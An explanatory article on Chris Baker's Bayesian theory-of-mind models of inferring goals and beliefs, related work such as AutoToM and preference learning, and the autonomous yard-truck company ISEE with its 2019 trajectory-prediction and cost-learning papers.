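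Twenty people from the MIT pool watched 56 short animations of two aliens in a maze and judged whether each was approaching the other, avoiding it, or impossible to tell. The aliens moved in the same few ways throughout, while the researchers varied the length of the paths and the position of the gaps in a wall. When two aliens moved towards each other, the rival model always classified both as approaching. But with the gaps in certain places, people rated one alien's movement as ambiguous even though it was heading straight for the other, because it might equally have been running for a way out. The level-2 model also classified this movement as ambiguous.

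The pattern is good evidence that observers consider where a path could lead, not just its direction. There is much weaker evidence that they also think each alien has an idea of the other's goal. Baker shows the ratings beside the level-2 model's predictions but gives no correlation, and he concedes that separating the two levels needs further work.

### Helping and hindering

Approaching someone always looks much the same, but there are countless ways to help. One can push a friend up a hill, clear the path or just step aside. Ullman, Baker and colleagues, in *Help or Hinder*, therefore defined helping by what the helper wants, regardless of how it moves. The reward of a helper or hinderer j is

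reward of j = ρ × (expected reward of i) − cost of j's action

where i is the other agent. If ρ is positive, j gains when i does and will help. If ρ is negative, j gains when i loses and will hinder. The size of ρ sets how much trouble j will take over it. To calculate the expected reward, j needs a model of i's goal and plans, so the observer has to infer what i wants in order to tell what j is up to.

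The researchers showed 20 adults a maze containing a flower, a tree and two agents. The small agent wanted to reach either the flower or the tree, and about 40 percent of its moves failed. The large agent could push the small one, as well as a boulder that appeared in half of the 24 scenarios. The large agent might want the flower or the tree for itself, or want to help or hinder the small agent. Each scenario stopped at four points, making 96 stimuli, and at each stop participants chose a goal for each agent.

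Overall, the planning model's correlation with people's judgments of the large agent's goals was 0.83, compared with 0.77 for a model based on ten visual cues, such as the distance to each object and how it was changing. The cue-based model was better at recognising when the large agent wanted the flower or the tree, but much worse at telling helping from hindering, where its correlation was 0.44 against the planning model's 0.73. In one scenario, the large agent stepped off the flower and blocked the small one's way to it. This was strong evidence of hindering for both people and the planning model, but the cue-based model was still uncertain eight frames later.

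The rival model's overall score was partly due to overfitting. When Ullman and colleagues fitted it to the scenarios without a boulder and tested it on those with one, its correlation fell to 0.42. When they swapped the two sets, it was 0.36. The cues that go with helping in one setting evidently don't predict it as well in another. The researchers didn't test the planning model in quite the same way, since they chose the range of its reward settings to suit the whole set of stimuli.

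The planning model's mistakes came from assuming that helpers avoid unnecessary effort. In one scenario, the small agent was already close to the flower when the large one came up behind it, pushed it one step and went off to the tree. People saw this as help, but the model didn't classify it that way, because the small agent would probably have reached the flower anyway and a rational helper wouldn't have made the trip. The model also can't explain why people help with goals they think are hopeless, since its helpers act only if the other agent has some chance of a reward.

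### From small grids to written stories

All of these worlds are tiny, and the researchers supplied every possible answer in advance. The 2011 model gave each truck one of seven values, from −20 to 100, which makes 343 possible sets of desires. The program had to solve a planning problem for each set, then compare the sets in combination with a grid of possible beliefs. In the thesis, Baker accepts that nobody could list every hypothesis for a realistic setting. Exact planning in a POMDP is also intractable in general, although approximate methods can handle some problems with millions of states.

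Baker and colleagues answer that the model describes what people infer, and that people may reach the same conclusions with less computation. An observer could, for instance, guess the student's beliefs, use them to infer his desires, and then correct the beliefs. The 2017 experiments don't test whether people do this. The researchers also left open whether the approach could handle beliefs that people express in language, such as what Harold thinks Julie wants him to think.

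*Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) compares how people and a Bayesian model rate sentences about what a player believes. The player knows where some keys are hidden, but the participants do not. They watch the player, choose the goals the player might have, and rate the sentences.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *AutoToM*, use a language model to do the modeller's job. Given a story and a question about someone's mind, the language model proposes a small Bayesian model with only the variables that seem necessary. It also suggests possible values for them and estimates the probabilities used in Bayes' rule. If the resulting answer is too uncertain, the program adds another variable, such as a goal or a belief, or includes an earlier moment of the story. It keeps a change only if the gain in certainty outweighs a penalty for complexity.

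One of the program's test stories is about a florist, Kavya, who sees some fresh roses. A monkey damages them without her knowledge, and she starts arranging them in a bouquet for a customer. The program's first model contains the roses, what Kavya sees and what she believes, and it gives a 50 percent probability that she believes the roses are fresh. The program then adds her action and her goal. These are evidence that she believes the roses are fresh, because someone who wants a beautiful bouquet would be unlikely to start one with roses she knew were damaged.

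In an early version of the paper, AutoToM answered 81 percent of the questions correctly on average across five benchmarks. GPT-4o, the language model it was built on, got 63 percent on its own. Models that the researchers specified by hand for each benchmark scored 83 percent, so automating that work reduced accuracy only slightly. A version that always used a POMDP did well on problems that suited one but poorly on others, and it needed far more computation. The published version also outperformed large reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

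These results largely address the complaint that a person has to build each model by hand. But AutoToM lacks the guarantees of exact Bayesian inference, because a language model estimates the probabilities, and it sometimes proposes irrelevant hypotheses or misses a variable that matters. GPT-4o is also long out of date, so its 18-point deficit is a poor guide to how much a current model would gain from the same help. Most of the benchmarks reward correct answers, whereas Baker wanted to predict people's answers, including how uncertain they were. Zhang and colleagues did include his kind of test, using food-truck scenarios, and they report that AutoToM can produce confidence estimates like those of people.

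### Learning what people want

The food-truck studies matter for *value learning*, in which an AI system infers what people want, for instance from their behaviour, instead of being told. A program that assumed, like TrueBelief, that the student knows where all the trucks are would treat his detour as noise and conclude from his lunch that he prefers Korean food to Lebanese. It would learn nothing about whether he likes Mexican food, because it would assume he knew the Mexican truck was absent and had no reason to look for it. If it later ordered lunch for him, it would choose Korean food.

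Two of Baker's co-authors on the helping study, Owain Evans and Noah Goodman, extended this point to machine learning. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, a 2016 paper with Andreas Stuhlmüller, they argued that a system will misjudge what people value if it assumes their choices are close to optimal. People have false beliefs and make choices that conflict with their earlier plans. For example, someone may set out for a vegetarian restaurant, pass a doughnut shop and give in. A program that ignored temptation would infer that this person simply prefers doughnuts.

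They built such errors into the model of the agent and inferred them along with the preferences. Taking a longer route to avoid the doughnut shop is then evidence that a person prefers healthier food and knows she has a weakness for doughnuts. In an experiment, people who saw the same choices as the model also explained them by systematic departures from optimal behaviour. However, each kind of error the model allows for adds another possible explanation of the same route, so more observations, or better assumptions about people, are needed to tell the explanations apart.

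## ISEE and the attempt to give vehicles common sense

Baker, Yibiao Zhao and Debbie Yu founded ISEE in 2017 to build software that could work out what other drivers are about to do, a version of the problem Baker had studied at MIT. When a car joins a highway, its sensors can measure how other vehicles are moving, but whether it is safe to pull out depends on what their drivers do next. Tenenbaum became an adviser to the company.

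Yu had a background in technology startups. Baker was Tenenbaum's doctoral student. Zhao earned a PhD in computer vision at UCLA and then came to MIT as a postdoc, according to MIT Technology Review's speaker biography *Yibiao Zhao*. In 2019, FreightWaves' *Firm that backed Lyft, Facebook bets on autonomous trucks* incorrectly described both Baker and Zhao as Tenenbaum's former doctoral students.

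### What the company meant by common sense

On its website, ISEE says it originally aimed to build AI that understands "the physics, psychology, and causality of complex situations". When a car is merging near a truck, for example, physics would cover how quickly the truck can brake, psychology would cover whether its driver means to let the car in, and causality would cover what the driver will do if the car edges forward.

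Zhao gave a fuller account to Reints (2018) in *This Startup Wants to Bring 'Common Sense' to Self-Driving Cars*, describing software with two parts. Deep learning handled skills that become automatic for human drivers with practice, such as staying in a lane. A "common sense engine" handled merges, lane changes and intersections, where a driver has to predict what others will do and consider several possible futures. Zhao didn't explain how the engine worked, but he said it helped the car predict what others might do in the next two seconds and was meant to cope with new situations by using general knowledge and a handful of past experiences.

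Baker's research was part of the pitch to investors. The Engine, a venture firm founded by MIT, led ISEE's first funding round and writes in its profile of the company that Zhao and Baker based the technology on theory of mind. It also credits ISEE with being the first to merge onto a highway in heavy snow. The Engine had a financial interest in ISEE and gives no test results to support the snow claim.

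Two technical papers from 2019 are better evidence of what the team was working on. Baker and Yibiao Zhao co-wrote both, mostly with university researchers.

### Forecasting paths with Multi-Agent Tensor Fusion

The first paper, *Multi-Agent Tensor Fusion for Contextual Trajectory Prediction* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2019), is about forecasting where nearby vehicles and pedestrians will move in the next few seconds. Its lead author, Tianyang Zhao, is not the Zhao who runs ISEE. The researchers wanted a network that could account for both the road layout and any number of other vehicles.

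Their program begins with a recurrent network, which reads a sequence one step at a time and keeps a running summary. This network condenses each vehicle's last three seconds of movement into a list of numbers. A convolutional network, which picks out local patterns in images, turns an overhead picture of the road into a coarse grid of features.

The program then places each vehicle's numbers on the same grid, in the square for its latest position. This combined grid is the "multi-agent tensor" of the title. Further convolutional layers combine the numbers in each square with those in neighbouring squares, at several scales, so that the numbers for a car also reflect the truck beside it and the exit ahead. The program then takes the numbers from each vehicle's square and adds them to the original summary of its movement. A second recurrent network turns the total into a future path.

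Two drivers with identical pasts may still act differently, so the full model includes random numbers in its calculation and produces a different forecast each time. The researchers trained it against a second network that learned to tell the model's forecasts from real paths, a setup called a generative adversarial network (GAN). For one car approaching a highway exit, the forecasts included both taking the exit and driving on.

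The main test used recordings of about 6,000 vehicles on a straight 640-metre stretch of the US-101 freeway. The table shows root-mean-square errors in metres, which give extra weight to large misses.

| Method | 1 s | 2 s | 3 s | 4 s | 5 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 0.73 | 1.78 | 3.13 | 4.78 | 6.68 |
| Recurrent network alone | 0.66 | 1.62 | 2.94 | 4.63 | 6.63 |
| C-VGMM + VIM (statistical model of interacting vehicles) | 0.66 | 1.56 | 2.75 | 4.24 | 5.99 |
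| Tensor fusion, single forecast | 0.67 | 1.51 | 2.51 | 3.71 | 5.12 |
| GAIL-GRU (imitation of human drivers) | 0.69 | 1.51 | 2.55 | 3.65 | 4.71 |
| Social Conv (convolutional rival) | 0.61 | 1.27 | 2.09 | 3.10 | 4.37 |
| Tensor fusion, full model | 0.66 | 1.34 | 2.08 | 2.97 | 4.13 |

The full model had the smallest errors from three seconds onwards, and Social Conv was more accurate before that. However, the full model's figures are for the best of three forecasts, which the researchers chose by comparing all three with what the vehicle did next, and a car on the road can't do that. When the network made only one forecast, it did worse than Social Conv at every interval, so these results don't show that it was the better forecaster.

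The other conditions also weren't equal. Social Conv learned from data with labels for manoeuvres such as lane changes, while the new network didn't use such labels. GAIL-GRU had access to the other vehicles' actual future paths.

Adding the overhead picture did not improve forecasts on US-101, where the lanes are nearly straight, but it did on a Massachusetts highway with curves, entrances and exits. There, information about other vehicles was more useful for short-range forecasts, and information about the road was more useful for longer ones.

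The researchers also tested the network on pedestrians. On one standard collection of crowd recordings, its average error was 0.48 metres, compared with 0.57 for an earlier GAN, counting only the best of each model's twenty forecasts. On another, from the Stanford campus, its error was 22.59 pixels, compared with 16.27 for a program called Sophie. Sophie used attention, a technique in which a network learns which other agents matter most to each forecast. The researchers object that the computation required for attention grows with the square of the number of agents, whereas for tensor fusion it grows only in proportion to that number. Attention-based models have nevertheless surpassed these 2019 results, and researchers now usually compare such models on much larger collections of driving data.

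### Learning a cost function from drivers

The second paper is closer to Baker's earlier work. Xu, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Energy-Based Continuous Inverse Optimal Control*, set out to infer from recorded driving what drivers try to avoid. They express this as a cost function and assume that drivers are more likely to choose cheaper manoeuvres:

P(u | situation) ∝ exp(−cost of u)

Here u is a sequence of steering and acceleration commands covering the next few seconds. Baker's softmax rule has the same form but applies to one step at a time. His agents had at most nine options in each square, so a program could add up the probabilities exactly. Steering and acceleration vary continuously, which makes the exact sum intractable, so the researchers had to use sampling.

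In the basic version, the cost is a weighted sum of ten measurements, including the distance from the centre of the lane, the difference from the speed limit, the distance to the nearest obstacle, and how sharply the driver steers or accelerates. The researchers chose the measurements, and the program learns the weights by alternating between two steps.

First, it generates driving of its own. It starts with controls that keep the car going straight and adjusts the whole sequence 64 times by the rule

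new u = u − (δ²/2) × (slope of the cost at u) + δ × random noise

where δ sets the size of the adjustment. The slope term moves the controls towards cheaper driving, and the noise keeps the program from always settling on the same manoeuvre. A simple model of a car's motion converts the controls into positions.

Second, it compares the generated driving with the recorded driving and changes each weight:

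new weight = old weight + step size × (generated average − recorded average)

If the generated cars average 0.8 metres from the centre of the lane and the real ones 0.3 metres, a step size of 0.1 raises the weight on that distance by 0.05. The higher weight penalises leaving the centre more, so the next generated cars stay closer to it. The weights stop changing once the averages for the generated and real cars match.

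Xu and colleagues used 44,000 four-second trajectories that an autonomous vehicle recorded on repeated trips along a Massachusetts highway, and 96,512 five-second trajectories from US-101. The first second of each US-101 trajectory served as history. The table gives root-mean-square errors in metres. GAIL learns to imitate drivers' actions directly, and the Laplace method is an earlier form of inverse optimal control that approximates the probabilities. The two "cheapest path" versions replace random sampling with a search for the manoeuvre with the lowest cost.

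| Method | Mass. 1 s | Mass. 2 s | Mass. 3 s | US-101 1 s | US-101 2 s | US-101 3 s | US-101 4 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 0.340 | 0.544 | 1.023 | 0.569 | 1.623 | 3.075 | 4.919 |
| Laplace method | 0.386 | 0.617 | 0.987 | 0.503 | 1.468 | 2.801 | 4.530 |
| GAIL | 0.368 | 0.626 | 0.977 | 0.367 | 0.738 | 1.275 | 2.360 |
| New method, cheapest path (iLQR) | 0.307 | 0.491 | 0.786 | 0.351 | 0.603 | 0.969 | 1.874 |
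| New method, cheapest path (gradient descent) | 0.257 | 0.413 | 0.660 | 0.318 | 0.644 | 1.149 | 2.138 |
| New method, sampling (average) | 0.255 | 0.401 | 0.637 | 0.311 | 0.575 | 0.880 | 1.860 |

Sampling had the lowest error throughout, with the error averaged over its samples rather than taken from the best one. The methods it was compared with were weak in Massachusetts, where both of the other learning methods did worse than assuming constant velocity over the first two seconds.

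The US-101 figures need more caution. Those recordings contain positions but no steering or acceleration, so the researchers reconstructed the controls with their model of a car. They treated the reconstructed paths as noiseless data, although these differed from the recorded paths by 0.97 metres, more than the new method's three-second error of 0.88 metres. The figures also can't be compared directly with the tensor-fusion results from the same freeway.

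These tests also simplified the task by treating the future paths of all other vehicles as known and unaffected by what the car did. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a real system would have to predict them. In a further test on US-101, they dropped this simplification and generated controls for up to 64 vehicles at once. The error after four seconds rose to 2.262 metres, still less than half that of a multi-vehicle version of GAIL (4.962).

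The researchers also invented six awkward situations. When a car ahead braked suddenly, the program overtook it if the next lane was free and braked if vehicles on both sides blocked the way. These responses are sensible, but six made-up cases are only a demonstration.

### How these methods differ from Baker's MIT models

Inverse optimal control and inverse planning both assume that low-cost behaviour is more likely. Baker's maze observer is given the cost of walking and infers where a particular agent is going, whereas the driving program learns how much drivers in general care about ten things. Two of those are distances to a goal point, but the program doesn't infer which goal a driver has. It also learns a single cost function for everyone, so it treats any difference between an impatient driver and a cautious one as chance.

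Tensor fusion has no explicit goals or costs. It may learn from recorded traffic that cars drifting towards an exit usually take it, and that may be enough for forecasting. Baker's models, however, could interpret a path through a new maze without training examples, provided that someone had listed the possible goals.

Neither method represents beliefs, although doing so was the main advance of the food-truck model. Suppose a forklift driver is about to cross a yard, and a parked trailer hides an approaching truck from her. An observer using BToM would work out that she can't see the truck and expect her to keep going. The learned cost function penalises closeness to an obstacle whether or not the driver can see it, so it would wrongly favour paths on which she avoids the truck. Tensor fusion could predict her path correctly only if its training data included enough similar cases.

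The comparison is unfair, because Baker built his MIT models to match people's judgments, while a vehicle needs to predict quickly where the forklift will be in two seconds. The cost-function program produced a full forecast in about a tenth of a second. Still, the two papers fall well short of the "psychology" in ISEE's mission. In its 2019 article, FreightWaves reported that ISEE described its approach as Multi-Agent Tensor Fusion. The article then used the food-truck study to illustrate the company's thinking, although the network contains nothing like that study's model of a mind.

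### From Boston streets to freight yards

ISEE's first test vehicle was Yu's own car, a hybrid Lexus SUV. Zhao told Reints that the team got it driving in two weeks, working in a cold garage in the winter of 2017. ISEE says its test cars later drove safely on congested Boston roads. In 2018, the company fitted its system to a yard truck and a semi-truck.

The company first tried highway freight. By 2018, it was hauling loads between Dallas and Houston for a large e-commerce customer, and Zhao says the truck could drive for hours without human intervention. He recalled in FreightWaves' *How private yards became autonomous trucking's most promising frontier* (June 2026) that demonstrations were easy. A commercial service was much harder because a highway truck has to keep driving safely even after something fails. Customers suggested he look at their yards instead, where trucks shuttle trailers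 between parking spaces and loading docks. Yards are private, speeds are low, workers wear safety vests, and a truck with a fault can simply stop.

That article dates the complete switch to yards to late 2018, but it was probably more gradual. In November 2018, Zhao still told Reints that ISEE was concentrating on self-driving cars. The Engine's profile, written a little over two years after the founding, promotes the technology for congested highways as well as shipping yards. ISEE's news page dates the launch of its yard-truck product to June 2021.

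Investors supported the company through the change. The Engine led a seed round of $2.7 million. Founders Fund, whose partners include Peter Thiel, followed with $15 million in November 2019, according to Business Insider's *This autonomous trucking startup out of MIT wants computers to think* (2019). It then led a $40 million round in November 2022. Early customers included the shipping company Maersk and the yard operator Lazer Spot, according to de Wolff's profile for MIT's Startup Exchange, *Common sense artificial intelligence*.

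In February 2024, ISEE announced what it called the world's first commercial deployment of a fleet of autonomous yard trucks. In April 2025, ISEE and the truck manufacturer TICO announced a vehicle with the autonomous system built in, which was already in use at a large logistics company's hub.

By June 2026, ISEE had more than 20 autonomous vehicles at customer sites, making thousands of trailer moves a week. FreightWaves reported no safety incidents among them. The engineering firm FEV had assessed the company's safety case, its documented argument that the system is safe enough to use, against two international standards. One covers faults in a vehicle's electronics, and the other covers dangers that arise even when everything works as designed. ISEE was aiming for serial production in 2027 and said it was securing orders for hundreds of trucks.

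On 2 October 2026, ISEE (2026) announced a partnership with Holman, a company that leases, equips and manages vehicle fleets. ISEE presents the deal as a way to deploy more yard trucks. About 20 vehicles is still a small business for a nine-year-old company, and its planned expansion depends on arrangements like this one.

The two 2019 papers don't show what software these trucks run, and Zhao's recent explanations are about other problems, one of which is reversing. A trailer follows a truck that is driving forward, but when the truck backs up, small errors in the trailer's angle grow quickly. Trailers also differ in length and weight, so during the short drive to the parking space, ISEE's software learns how each one behaves. Another problem is connecting the air lines for a trailer's brakes. Truckinginfo's *ISEE unveils auto coupling system for autonomous yard trucks* describes a robotic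 arm on the back of the cab that locates the connectors, which vary in type and position between trailers.

Neither problem requires theory of mind. FreightWaves presents Baker and Zhao's MIT research as the foundation for trucks that work alongside forklift operators and visiting drivers. This is plausible, since those people can still act unexpectedly. But the low speeds and lack of public traffic that helped attract ISEE to yards also reduce how much a vehicle needs to infer about other people.

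Baker has been ISEE's chief scientist since at least about 2021, when de Wolff called him that, and FreightWaves still gave him that title in June 2026. In the FreightWaves article, he said the trucks park a trailer in a single attempt more than 98 percent of the time, and that a yard gains at least an hour per shift because the trucks run without breaks. In the interviews and company statements cited here, Baker does not comment on AI alignment, safety or governance.
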